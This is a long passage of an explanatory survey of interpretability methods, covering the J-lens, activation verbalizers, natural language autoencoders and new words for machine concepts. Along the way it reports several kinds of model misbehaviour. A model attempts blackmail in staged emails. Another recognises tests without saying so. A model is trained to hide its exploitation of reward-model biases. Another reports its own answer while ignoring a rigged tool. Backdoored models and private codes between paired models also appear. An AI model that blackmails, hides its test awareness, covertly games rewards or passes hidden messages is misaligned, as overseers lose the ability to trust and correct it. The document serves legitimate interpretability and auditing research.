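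The first two rows support the claim that the J-lens finds directions closer to the ones the model uses. The last row shows that reading the words isn't enough to tell which of them affect the answer. The J-lens shows "Texas" both at "Dallas" and, from layer 23, at the last word of the question, but changing it at the last word rarely changes the answer.

A self-described beginner reported the opposite result in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. But the main test was how well each lens predicted the model's next word, and Gurnee and colleagues had already found that the J-lens is the worst of the three at this. The J-lens also did worse at predicting words up to five positions ahead, where one would expect it to do better. These models are tiny and the logit lens works unusually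 well on GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about large models, but it does suggest that the J-lens isn't better on every model.

The most serious failure concerns detecting when a model has recognized a test without saying so, which many people hope the lens can do. In one promising case from Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read staged emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. After the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. Nanda is cautious about this result because the removal also stops the model from writing those words in its reasoning, which could itself affect the model's decision.

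Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its reply whenever it recognized a test, while no longer mentioning tests in its reasoning. The sign gave them a known answer, which they tried to predict from earlier activations using 22 scores based on how much probability the J-lens gave to words about tests or real use. None of the scores was consistently better than chance. Ten linear probes did no better, so the problem isn't specific to the lens. The researchers had built all these tools on the model before its extra training, which may have made the task harder.

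### Improved lenses

Several groups have tried to make the average less noisy. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of the position pairs accounts for most of the measured effect, and proposes using only those. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, which the interpretability website Neuronpedia presented in October 2026, sorts the activations at each layer into eight groups and averages the Jacobians within each group. It then combines the eight averages, giving more weight to those that help the lens reveal known unspoken steps, such as "heart" in a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. It also computes the Jacobians differently, so that less noise builds up across layers.

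Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the J++-lens on models with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret trigger switches on. They compared a model's weights before and after the backdoor was added, extracted the main directions of the change and read these as words. With the J++-lens, a word naming the backdoor ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, and it ranked higher than with the logit lens in all 12. Results were mixed when they read differences between activations instead of weights. Neither lens could recover a backdoor from activations on ordinary text if training had removed its traces from those activations.

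Nanda considers the J-lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. If the lender's lens shows "unstable" while the model reads an applicant's bank statements, someone still has to find out whether the word refers to her income and whether changing the activations behind it changes her score.

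## Translating activations into sentences

A reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" in a list has to guess how the words fit together. A language model given the activation could write "the text asks how many legs a spider has". It can take in an activation because its first layer takes in embeddings, which are also vectors. A researcher can write a prompt with a placeholder token and replace that token's embedding with an activation from the target model. The model given this prompt then continues it as if the activation were a word. A model that describes activations this way is called a verbalizer.

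### Asking an untrained model

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no training when the verbalizer is a copy of the target model. If it is a different model, researchers first have to train a map from the target model's vectors to the verbalizer's. Both methods take the activation at the last token of a text and insert it into a prompt that asks for something specific, such as the name of a city (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*). Researchers who test Patchscopes usually insert the activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and count the result as correct if any answer contains the right word.

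This approach is weak because an ordinary model was never trained on inputs that have a middle-layer activation in place of a word. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tested several methods on questions about short texts and scored each answer by how close its meaning was to the correct one. Patchscopes and SelfIE both scored about −0.2, while LatentQA, which trains the verbalizer, scored 0.33.

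### Training on questions with known answers

To train a verbalizer on questions, researchers need activations whose content they already know. LatentQA gets them by giving the target model an instruction. In one training example, a user tells a chatbot to include a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The researchers record the activations from this conversation and pair them with a question about how the chatbot engages the user. The right answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. LatentQA inserts the activations of all the tokens at one layer into its verbalizer, which provides more information than a single vector would.

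Activation oracles are verbalizers of the same type with broader training, which includes reproducing the text that came before the activation. Users can ask them about anything, for instance whether the lender's model represents an applicant's income as irregular. But the question also gives the oracle a hint about the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some oracles with a simple recipe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and found that rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated reason about memorable brand names.

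Most verbalizers read only the model they started from. Li and colleagues trained one model, Ministral, to read the activations of another, Llama. On questions about countries' currencies, accuracy was 0%, compared with 79% when Llama read its own activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* gets better results by putting a small network, called an adapter, between the two models to turn each activation into a series of vectors the verbalizer can use. The adapter first learns to help the verbalizer reproduce the original text, and then both learn to answer questions. For a new target model, researchers can keep the verbalizer and train only a new adapter. A verbalizer trained on Llama's activations did as well on those of a small Qwen model as one trained fully on Qwen. A small verbalizer can also read a larger model, which saves computation.

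### Answers that the prompt already contains

If a text mentions the United States, a verbalizer may answer "dollar" because the target model had retrieved that word. It may also have found only "United States" in the activation and supplied the dollar itself. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the same model the original text and the question, but no activations. These are the average scores on six types of question:

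| Model | Text only | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

They also trained a model to recover the text from the activations. Answering from the recovered text worked about as well as LatentQA on most question types. So a high score on these questions is not evidence that a verbalizer reports anything beyond the prompt.

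In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained only the target model on biographies of invented people, with invented countries and favourite foods. The target model learned these facts, but neither Patchscopes nor LatentQA answered any question correctly from its activations. When the verbalizer had also been trained on biographies from the same invented world, the two methods were right 15% to 47% of the time, depending on the question.

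The researchers then reversed the roles, so that the verbalizer had learned facts about the invented people and the target model had not. A method that reported only what was in the target model's activations should have answered every question wrong, but the methods scored between 12% and 50%. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky, since each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes gets many attempts. But the scores are consistent with the suspicion that the verbalizer reads a name from the activations and fills in the rest from what it has learned. A verbalizer for the lender's model could likewise recover the dates of an applicant's wages and infer that her income is irregular, even though the lender's model never made that inference.

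Karvonen and colleagues, who developed activation oracles, trained secrets into target models and found that the oracles could recover the secrets even though the conversations never mentioned them. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that reading activations can beat reading the whole conversation only in cases like this, because otherwise the conversation is enough to answer the question.

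### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Training on questions only works where researchers know the answers in advance. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented in May 2026, avoid this by working like a sparse autoencoder, except that the code between encoder and decoder is a passage of English. They build one as follows:

1. A copy of the target model becomes the verbalizer. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, with the activation in place of a special token, and it writes four or five short passages.
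2. A second copy becomes the reconstructor. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, without the original text, and outputs its estimate of the activation.
3. Both get a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would need to attend to at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
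4. Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer describes many activations, the reconstructor rebuilds each from its description, and the verbalizer's reward is higher when the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector is smaller. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions.
5. A penalty holds the verbalizer to readable English. It grows as the verbalizer's probabilities for the next word move away from those it had after the warm start.

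Steps 3 and 5 are necessary because the reward doesn't require English. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers ended up producing garbled text even though the reconstructions were improving.

The standard score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 for always guessing the mean activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start alone typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

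The reconstructor is also a language model, so a phrase like "a pancake recipe, halfway through the ingredients" may be enough for it to fill in much of the activation that such a text usually produces. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the text states 70% of what the activation contains.

The method takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer also generates about 500 tokens for every activation, which rules out describing every token of a long conversation.

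### Four cases with an outside check

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break, before the second line had begun, already mentioned a rabbit repeatedly. To test whether this plan affected the rhyme, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and they added the difference to the model's activation:

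new activation = activation + strength × (vector from edited text − vector from original text)

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But it worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the added vector may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's activations, odd numbers became much more common. Since the edit named no number, it probably affected something that came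 before the choice of number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

In the second case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the user's first obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In four other conversations, each of which ended in a different language, the descriptions also mentioned that language early. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

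In the third case, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491 and told the model to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. To check this, the researchers traced which sparse autoencoder features contributed to the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed one for 92 from the tool's output.

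The fourth test was an audit with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers in training, and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned about these biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study, so it did things like put chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to find the common cause of these behaviors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without seeing the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the verbalizer and in under 3% with other tools.

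This audit bears on the dispute about prompts because a request for an omelette recipe doesn't mention reward models, yet the descriptions did, and sometimes even named the Oxford study. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned the content of the invented documents. Li and colleagues' results raise the question of whether it read the motive from the activation or recalled it after detecting chocolate. The difference matters little to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it matters if the description is used as evidence of what the model computed for that particular recipe.

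### Thoughts about being tested

Like the J-lens, these descriptions might reveal that a model has recognized a test without saying so. In tests of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while programming, the descriptions contained signs that it had recognized the test 16% of the time, although it never mentioned this. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations.

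Nobody can directly verify what the model represents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure of test awareness changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards activations associated with being tested and fell when they steered it away. It generally fell or stayed the same when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks these changes, but object that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would track them just as well, so the results don't confirm the verbalizer's wording. In the blackmail test, the measure even showed less awareness than the model expressed openly, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens of each long response.

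### Invented names and useful hints

The descriptions contain many false statements. A verbalizer describing a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were more often right than names or quotations, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. For the Claude models, the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training.

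In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and had a language model check each claim against the source text. The share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support rose as reconstruction improved. For four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, this share was between 76% and 93%. Their descriptions were still informative enough that another language model, seeing only a description, picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

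One example suggests how both can be true. The source gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description offers several wrong names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", but these still indicate that a full name has just appeared, and they come close to its spelling. A reconstructor can use such hints, so the reward does little to discourage them.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) gave a verbalizer a warm start on entirely implausible statements. After the full training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet its fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal start. Even with the normal start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

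In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, changed one claim at a time to a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got detectably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The share of claims that reflect the activation is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases in which the activation was known to contain the topic. Paraphrasing a whole description did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it. Reconstruction quality therefore seems to depend on the description's general subject, and many of the specific facts may not have been in the activation.

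### Private codes and worsening prose

Two models that train together could also come to use phrases in ways that readers wouldn't suspect. For example, the verbalizer might write "a wet afternoon" whenever a buyer pays in cash. The reconstructor would learn this convention and the score would improve, but readers would wrongly think the phrase described the weather.

Dingeto found codes like this in a small artificial setting. A program filled in templates for stories and sales, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with the standard training, the reconstructor learned to depend on some false wording. A second reconstructor, not trained on the pair's descriptions, was mostly unaffected by this wording but still responded to the true claims, which shows that the code was private to the pair.

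Descriptions from large autoencoders show few signs of codes so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only slightly each time. Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions from one released autoencoder. The median rewording moved the rebuilt vector only 2% as far as swapping in another activation's description would have. Shuffling the words moved it 15% as far, so word order may carry some of the information. About one rewording in twenty seriously damaged the reconstruction, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

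Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the quality of the writing decline steadily during training. In Lek and colleagues' reruns, each description gained 0.7 to 1 defects, such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and filler. Nothing in the reward favours good prose, and the penalty only slows the drift away from the original style.

### The right activation and the wrong account

In October 2026 Šekrst and Geld argued that these errors follow from the training objective, which rewards text that identifies an activation whether or not it describes what the activation does. If a reconstructor recovers Texas equally well from "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State", both phrases earn the same reward, though only the first shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

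Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the reward favours truth. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting a false claim related to the text also did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. Both results would be expected if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, since true claims are the closest on average. All the deleted claims were also about the text, and none were about what the model was doing, which is the kind an auditor cares about.

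Denamganaï tested the distinction later that month on an autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, using the reconstructor as the judge. The verbalizer's description served as the true account. The reconstructor turned each account into a vector, and the account whose vector was closer to the real activation was judged correct. This choice of judge favours the method, because the reconstructor had been trained with the verbalizer and, unlike a human judge, could compare each account with the activation.

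| Rival accounts | Share of comparisons the true account won |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of other activations | 100% (320 of 320) |
| The same description with one false claim | 60% |
| The same description with one, two or four false claims | 56% to 64% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one conversation, the rival account differed only in giving the subject of the user's question as copyright instead of trademarks. The rebuilt vector already missed the real activation by about 22 degrees, and a rival with one false claim added only 0.06 degrees to this error on average. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true added more, at 1.78 degrees.

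The perfect score in the first row is weaker evidence than it seems, because a summary of the prompt would also be enough to tell one conversation from another. The weak scores are uncertain too. The main one comes from 35 conversations, and its margin of error includes 50%. The experiment also assumes that the verbalizer's own description is true, but Lek and colleagues found that the source supported only about 7% of the claims from the autoencoder released for the same model. If the word the researcher replaced was often wrong already, many comparisons were between two false claims, and a result near 50% would be unsurprising. The experiment is still good evidence that the score can't be used to verify a single detail.

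### Themes, training signals and tests

Anthropic advises reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to what recurs across tokens, and confirming a finding by other means before relying on it. Confirmation worked for the Russian replies, where the researchers could look for the faulty training data. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice is hardest to follow when people most need the tool. A company that suspects its model of hiding a goal has no planted documents to find and no record of the model's intentions to check the description against.

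Lek and colleagues changed the training signal instead. The ordinary reward scores the reconstructor on a single best guess, so useful information can go unrewarded. Suppose activations are equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the description is only "horizontal". This rules out two of the four directions, but the average of the remaining two is zero, the same as the average of all four. The reconstructor's best guess therefore doesn't improve, and the description gets no extra reward.

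The Flow-NLA method also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added and has it remove the noise. A noisy copy of "right" might lie halfway between "right" and "up". The word "horizontal" now rules out "up", so the reconstructor recovers "right" and the verbalizer is rewarded. The reward adds up the errors over many noise levels.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary reward | With Flow-NLA | Properties of the text identified, ordinary reward | With Flow-NLA |
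|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | 72% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 61% | 84% | 84% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81% | 73% | 78% | 78% |

The descriptions were about as useful as before and had fewer writing defects. But most of their claims still lacked support, and the new reward, like the old one, doesn't check whether claims are true. It rewards the verbalizer for more kinds of information, which seems to weaken the incentive to pile up suggestive details.

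Dingeto proposes training the target model alongside simple linear classifiers that predict chosen facts from its activations. The classifiers' errors count against the model, so it learns to keep those facts readable. A separate probe can then check a verbalizer's claims about them. In a small language model, such a probe ranked true claims above false ones about 95% of the time, even after an adversary had rewritten the descriptions to make false claims while keeping a high reconstruction score. Without this training, the probe did no better than chance on the rewritten descriptions. The protection covers only facts that someone chose beforehand, so it wouldn't reveal a motive nobody had thought of.

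Šekrst and Geld propose using the method from the rabbit experiment to test claims about what an activation does. Suppose a verbalizer outputs that the lender's model "treats the applicant's income as unstable because she changed employers". The lender can change "unstable" to "steady", reconstruct a vector from each version and compare the two. If they are the same, the reconstruction score never supported the claim, and the lender should mark it as unverified. If they differ, the lender can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the loan score rises. A rise would show that this direction affects the decision, but not that the model was already treating her income as unstable, because the added vector might have the same effect as adding "my income is steady" to her application.

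## Concepts for which people have no word

A verbalizer has to describe every activation in existing words. If a model draws a distinction that nobody has named, the best description can only be approximate. A word might be missing for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

Sometimes people already have the concept, and it is only missing from the word list. For example, a lender's list might not include "seasonal work", but someone can simply add it. The game-playing program had the same problem when it couldn't explain a failed move because its user had never mentioned skulls.

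Sometimes a concept has no name yet, but people could learn it. Before the word "doomscrolling" existed, people had to describe the habit at length. Chess programs seem to use such concepts, which even the best players have to learn from examples.

Sometimes no short symbol captures what a network represents, because it is a position on a continuous scale or curve. A word can name a range of positions, but specifying one position requires a number or a graph.

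It is hard to say how common each case is. The word-like part of an activation is small, but much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, so we can't estimate how many unnamed concepts a model has from the size of the rest.

### Counting characters along a line

The clearest example of a continuous curve comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to estimate how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is, because its tokens don't come with character counts. Yet in a text with lines of about 50 characters, it stays on the same line when the next word is "tin", which fits, and starts a new one when the next word is "aluminum", which doesn't.

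The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variation. A relative of the sparse autoencoder had found ten features for the count, each active over a stretch of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. At 50 characters, both are active, and their relative strengths indicate the count.

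A straight line would need a huge range to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant ones apart. The model also uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions harmed its predictions mainly where a line break came next, and substituting a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

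Someone could label the ten features "about 35 to 55 characters into the line" and so on. Each label would be true, but together they divide one smooth quantity into pieces, and anyone using them to explain the model also has to describe how all the pieces interact. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". The explanation is simpler with the curve. An attention head rotates it so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which produces a large dot product when the end of the line is near. But the researchers could draw the curve only because they knew which quantity to plot, and drawing one would be much harder for a quantity nobody had thought of.

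Even the obvious name, "character count", doesn't fit exactly. Probes could read the count only to within about five characters. Inserting "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes, also disrupted the prediction of a line break, even when the line's length stayed the same. Some of the attention heads that do the counting then attended to the "@@" as well as to the previous line break.

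### The argument for new words

A familiar name can hide differences like these. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, conclude that people need new words for machine concepts, and that machines need new words for some human ones. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and machines divide up the world differently. This holds even for concepts that they appear to share.
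2. Researchers tend to see human concepts in networks, and a familiar label encourages them to assume that the rest of its meaning applies too.
3. A long description avoids this mistake but is clumsy to use, and people can't easily combine it with other words.
4. A new word avoids both problems. It reminds people that the concept is unfamiliar, and they can use it in ordinary sentences.

One of their examples is OpenAI's "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose value tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They would call its concept "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out. They also think a good word needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys almost nothing.

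Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim take the first step as a premise and don't try to prove it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* provides some evidence against a strong version of that premise, since probes can find many human chess concepts in a program that has never seen a human game. They expect the gap to widen again as machines overtake people, and mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that surprised the best players. They also accept that new words don't make an explanation faithful. A reader who sees "sentiment" written with an M learns that there is a difference, but not what it is.

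### Training one word in a frozen model

They also tried the idea out. Their method adds a token to a language model's vocabulary and gives it an embedding. The researchers put the new word into ordinary requests and pair each request with a response they want and one they don't. Training then looks for

the embedding E that minimizes the average of L(request, wanted response, unwanted response)

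The loss L falls as the wanted response becomes more probable relative to the unwanted one. Training changes only the numbers in E, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked Google's Gemma to ensure that its answer had either 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000. None of its answers to the test questions were the right length. The researchers then replaced "ensure" with a new word trained on answers of the right length, and many more answers fell within the requested range.

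The second word stood for diversity. Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, with repeated tries. Random guessing would find it within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% after 100 tries. When the request included the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more, and its chance of finding the number rose steeply.

The researchers used both words to teach a human concept to a machine. Explaining a model requires the reverse, teaching people a machine's concept, which the researchers tried once. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and they trained a word on the highest-scoring answers against the lowest. Gemma wrote a full recipe in rich language when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good by this standard, and refused when asked for one that was "extremely not" good. The answers it had scored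 lowest were often refusals. The average scores for the two kinds of request were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, so the word captured some of Gemma's standard, but people still had to work out its meaning from examples.

### Asking the model what its new word means

Another way to find a new word's meaning is to ask the model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words in a later Gemma model for seven concepts, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers. The model could often describe what the words meant, although its training had included no definitions. For example, it described wrong answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

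Such a description might be invented, so the researchers put it into the request in place of the new word and measured the effect:

gap closed = (score with the description − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score)

In this test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65% of the gap. It also cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they work on models but make little sense to people.

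Longer descriptions did better. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini summarized the answers as an instruction.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

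People had chosen all seven concepts and could already describe them, so the results don't show that a model can explain a concept its users lack.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best evidence about unnamed concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for ideas that people don't have and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

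AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers began with positions where two versions of the program, one clearly stronger, preferred different moves. For each position they took the continuation that the search chose and some inferior ones that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · (activation in the chosen line) ≥ v · (activation in the rejected line)

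at every step compared. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and (4, 1) in the chosen line, and (1, 2) and (2, 3) in the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) gives 3 and 4 against 1 and 2, so it qualifies, while (0, 1) does not. For plans that prevent something, the inequality points the other way. Among the directions that qualify, the method prefers the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as well, so the search has to exclude it.)

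This produced many directions that were familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. A concept counted as teachable if this helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
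- **Novelty.** They ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions of each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it more accurately than the same number of human ones, however many they used. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidate concepts would pass both filters. The novelty filter is the weaker of the two because it compares the positions that arise in games. A concept could pass it because people rarely reach the positions where the concept matters, even if they would understand the concept at once.

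*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also tested whether such directions affect play. Strengthening them made AlphaZero better at puzzles on the matching theme. But people had already labelled these themes, so the test supports the method more than it supports any of the new concepts.

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player was tested on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

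| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The 2025 version prints the last player's final score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points that it reports fits 7 of 16, as does the 44% in the 2023 version.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster immediately put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position just enough for White to give up the queen later and still stand better. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved taking space instead of winning back material. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the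 lesson but failed to find its move in a new puzzle afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the player had probably not learned the concept.

### How much four players can show

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles out of four. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but it can't be below about 0.3 given these results. If the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

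The cause is even less clear. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The players may have learned the particular concepts, or they may only have become readier to consider strange-looking moves. The researchers raise the second possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. The final puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

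The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It suggests that outstanding players can pick up some of a machine's unfamiliar ideas from a few examples. It doesn't show what share of such ideas can be learned, or whether an ordinary club player could learn any. The study also conveyed the ideas without words. The researchers roughly describe one concept as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies.

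### Whether new words would help

A new word is useful only to people who can learn to use it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept this and recommend naming concepts just beyond what the learner already understands. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a person understands a machine concept if they can predict its value for new examples. By that standard, the grandmasters made progress but were still wrong more than half the time. Go players have also improved since AlphaGo by departing from traditional strategies, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). This is encouraging, although a player can copy a strong move without understanding the idea behind it.

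Another objection is that a long description in existing words may work as well as a new word. In the tests on Gemma, descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average and new words closed 92%. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions on another small model, Mistral 7B. For short answers the two were almost equal, at 95.5% for the new word and 94.8% for the instruction. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, at 85.7% compared with 69.2% for the new word.

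Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that a description may always be possible, but that people couldn't talk easily if they had to define "house" each time, and they would have no "houseboat" or "courthouse". It is uncertain whether trained words combine as well. When Park, Ramamurthi and Terry used both of their trained words in one request, the score for child-friendly answers fell to 23.4%. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had better results when they trained words together. One of these words stood for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, a concept that is hard to describe. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt. So a new word may be most useful where descriptions are poor, but most comparisons have used concepts that are easy to describe. These words are also still mainly a way of giving instructions.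 In the work on Gemma, the model could take them as input but not output them. Africa and Holmes (2026) have since removed this restriction in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

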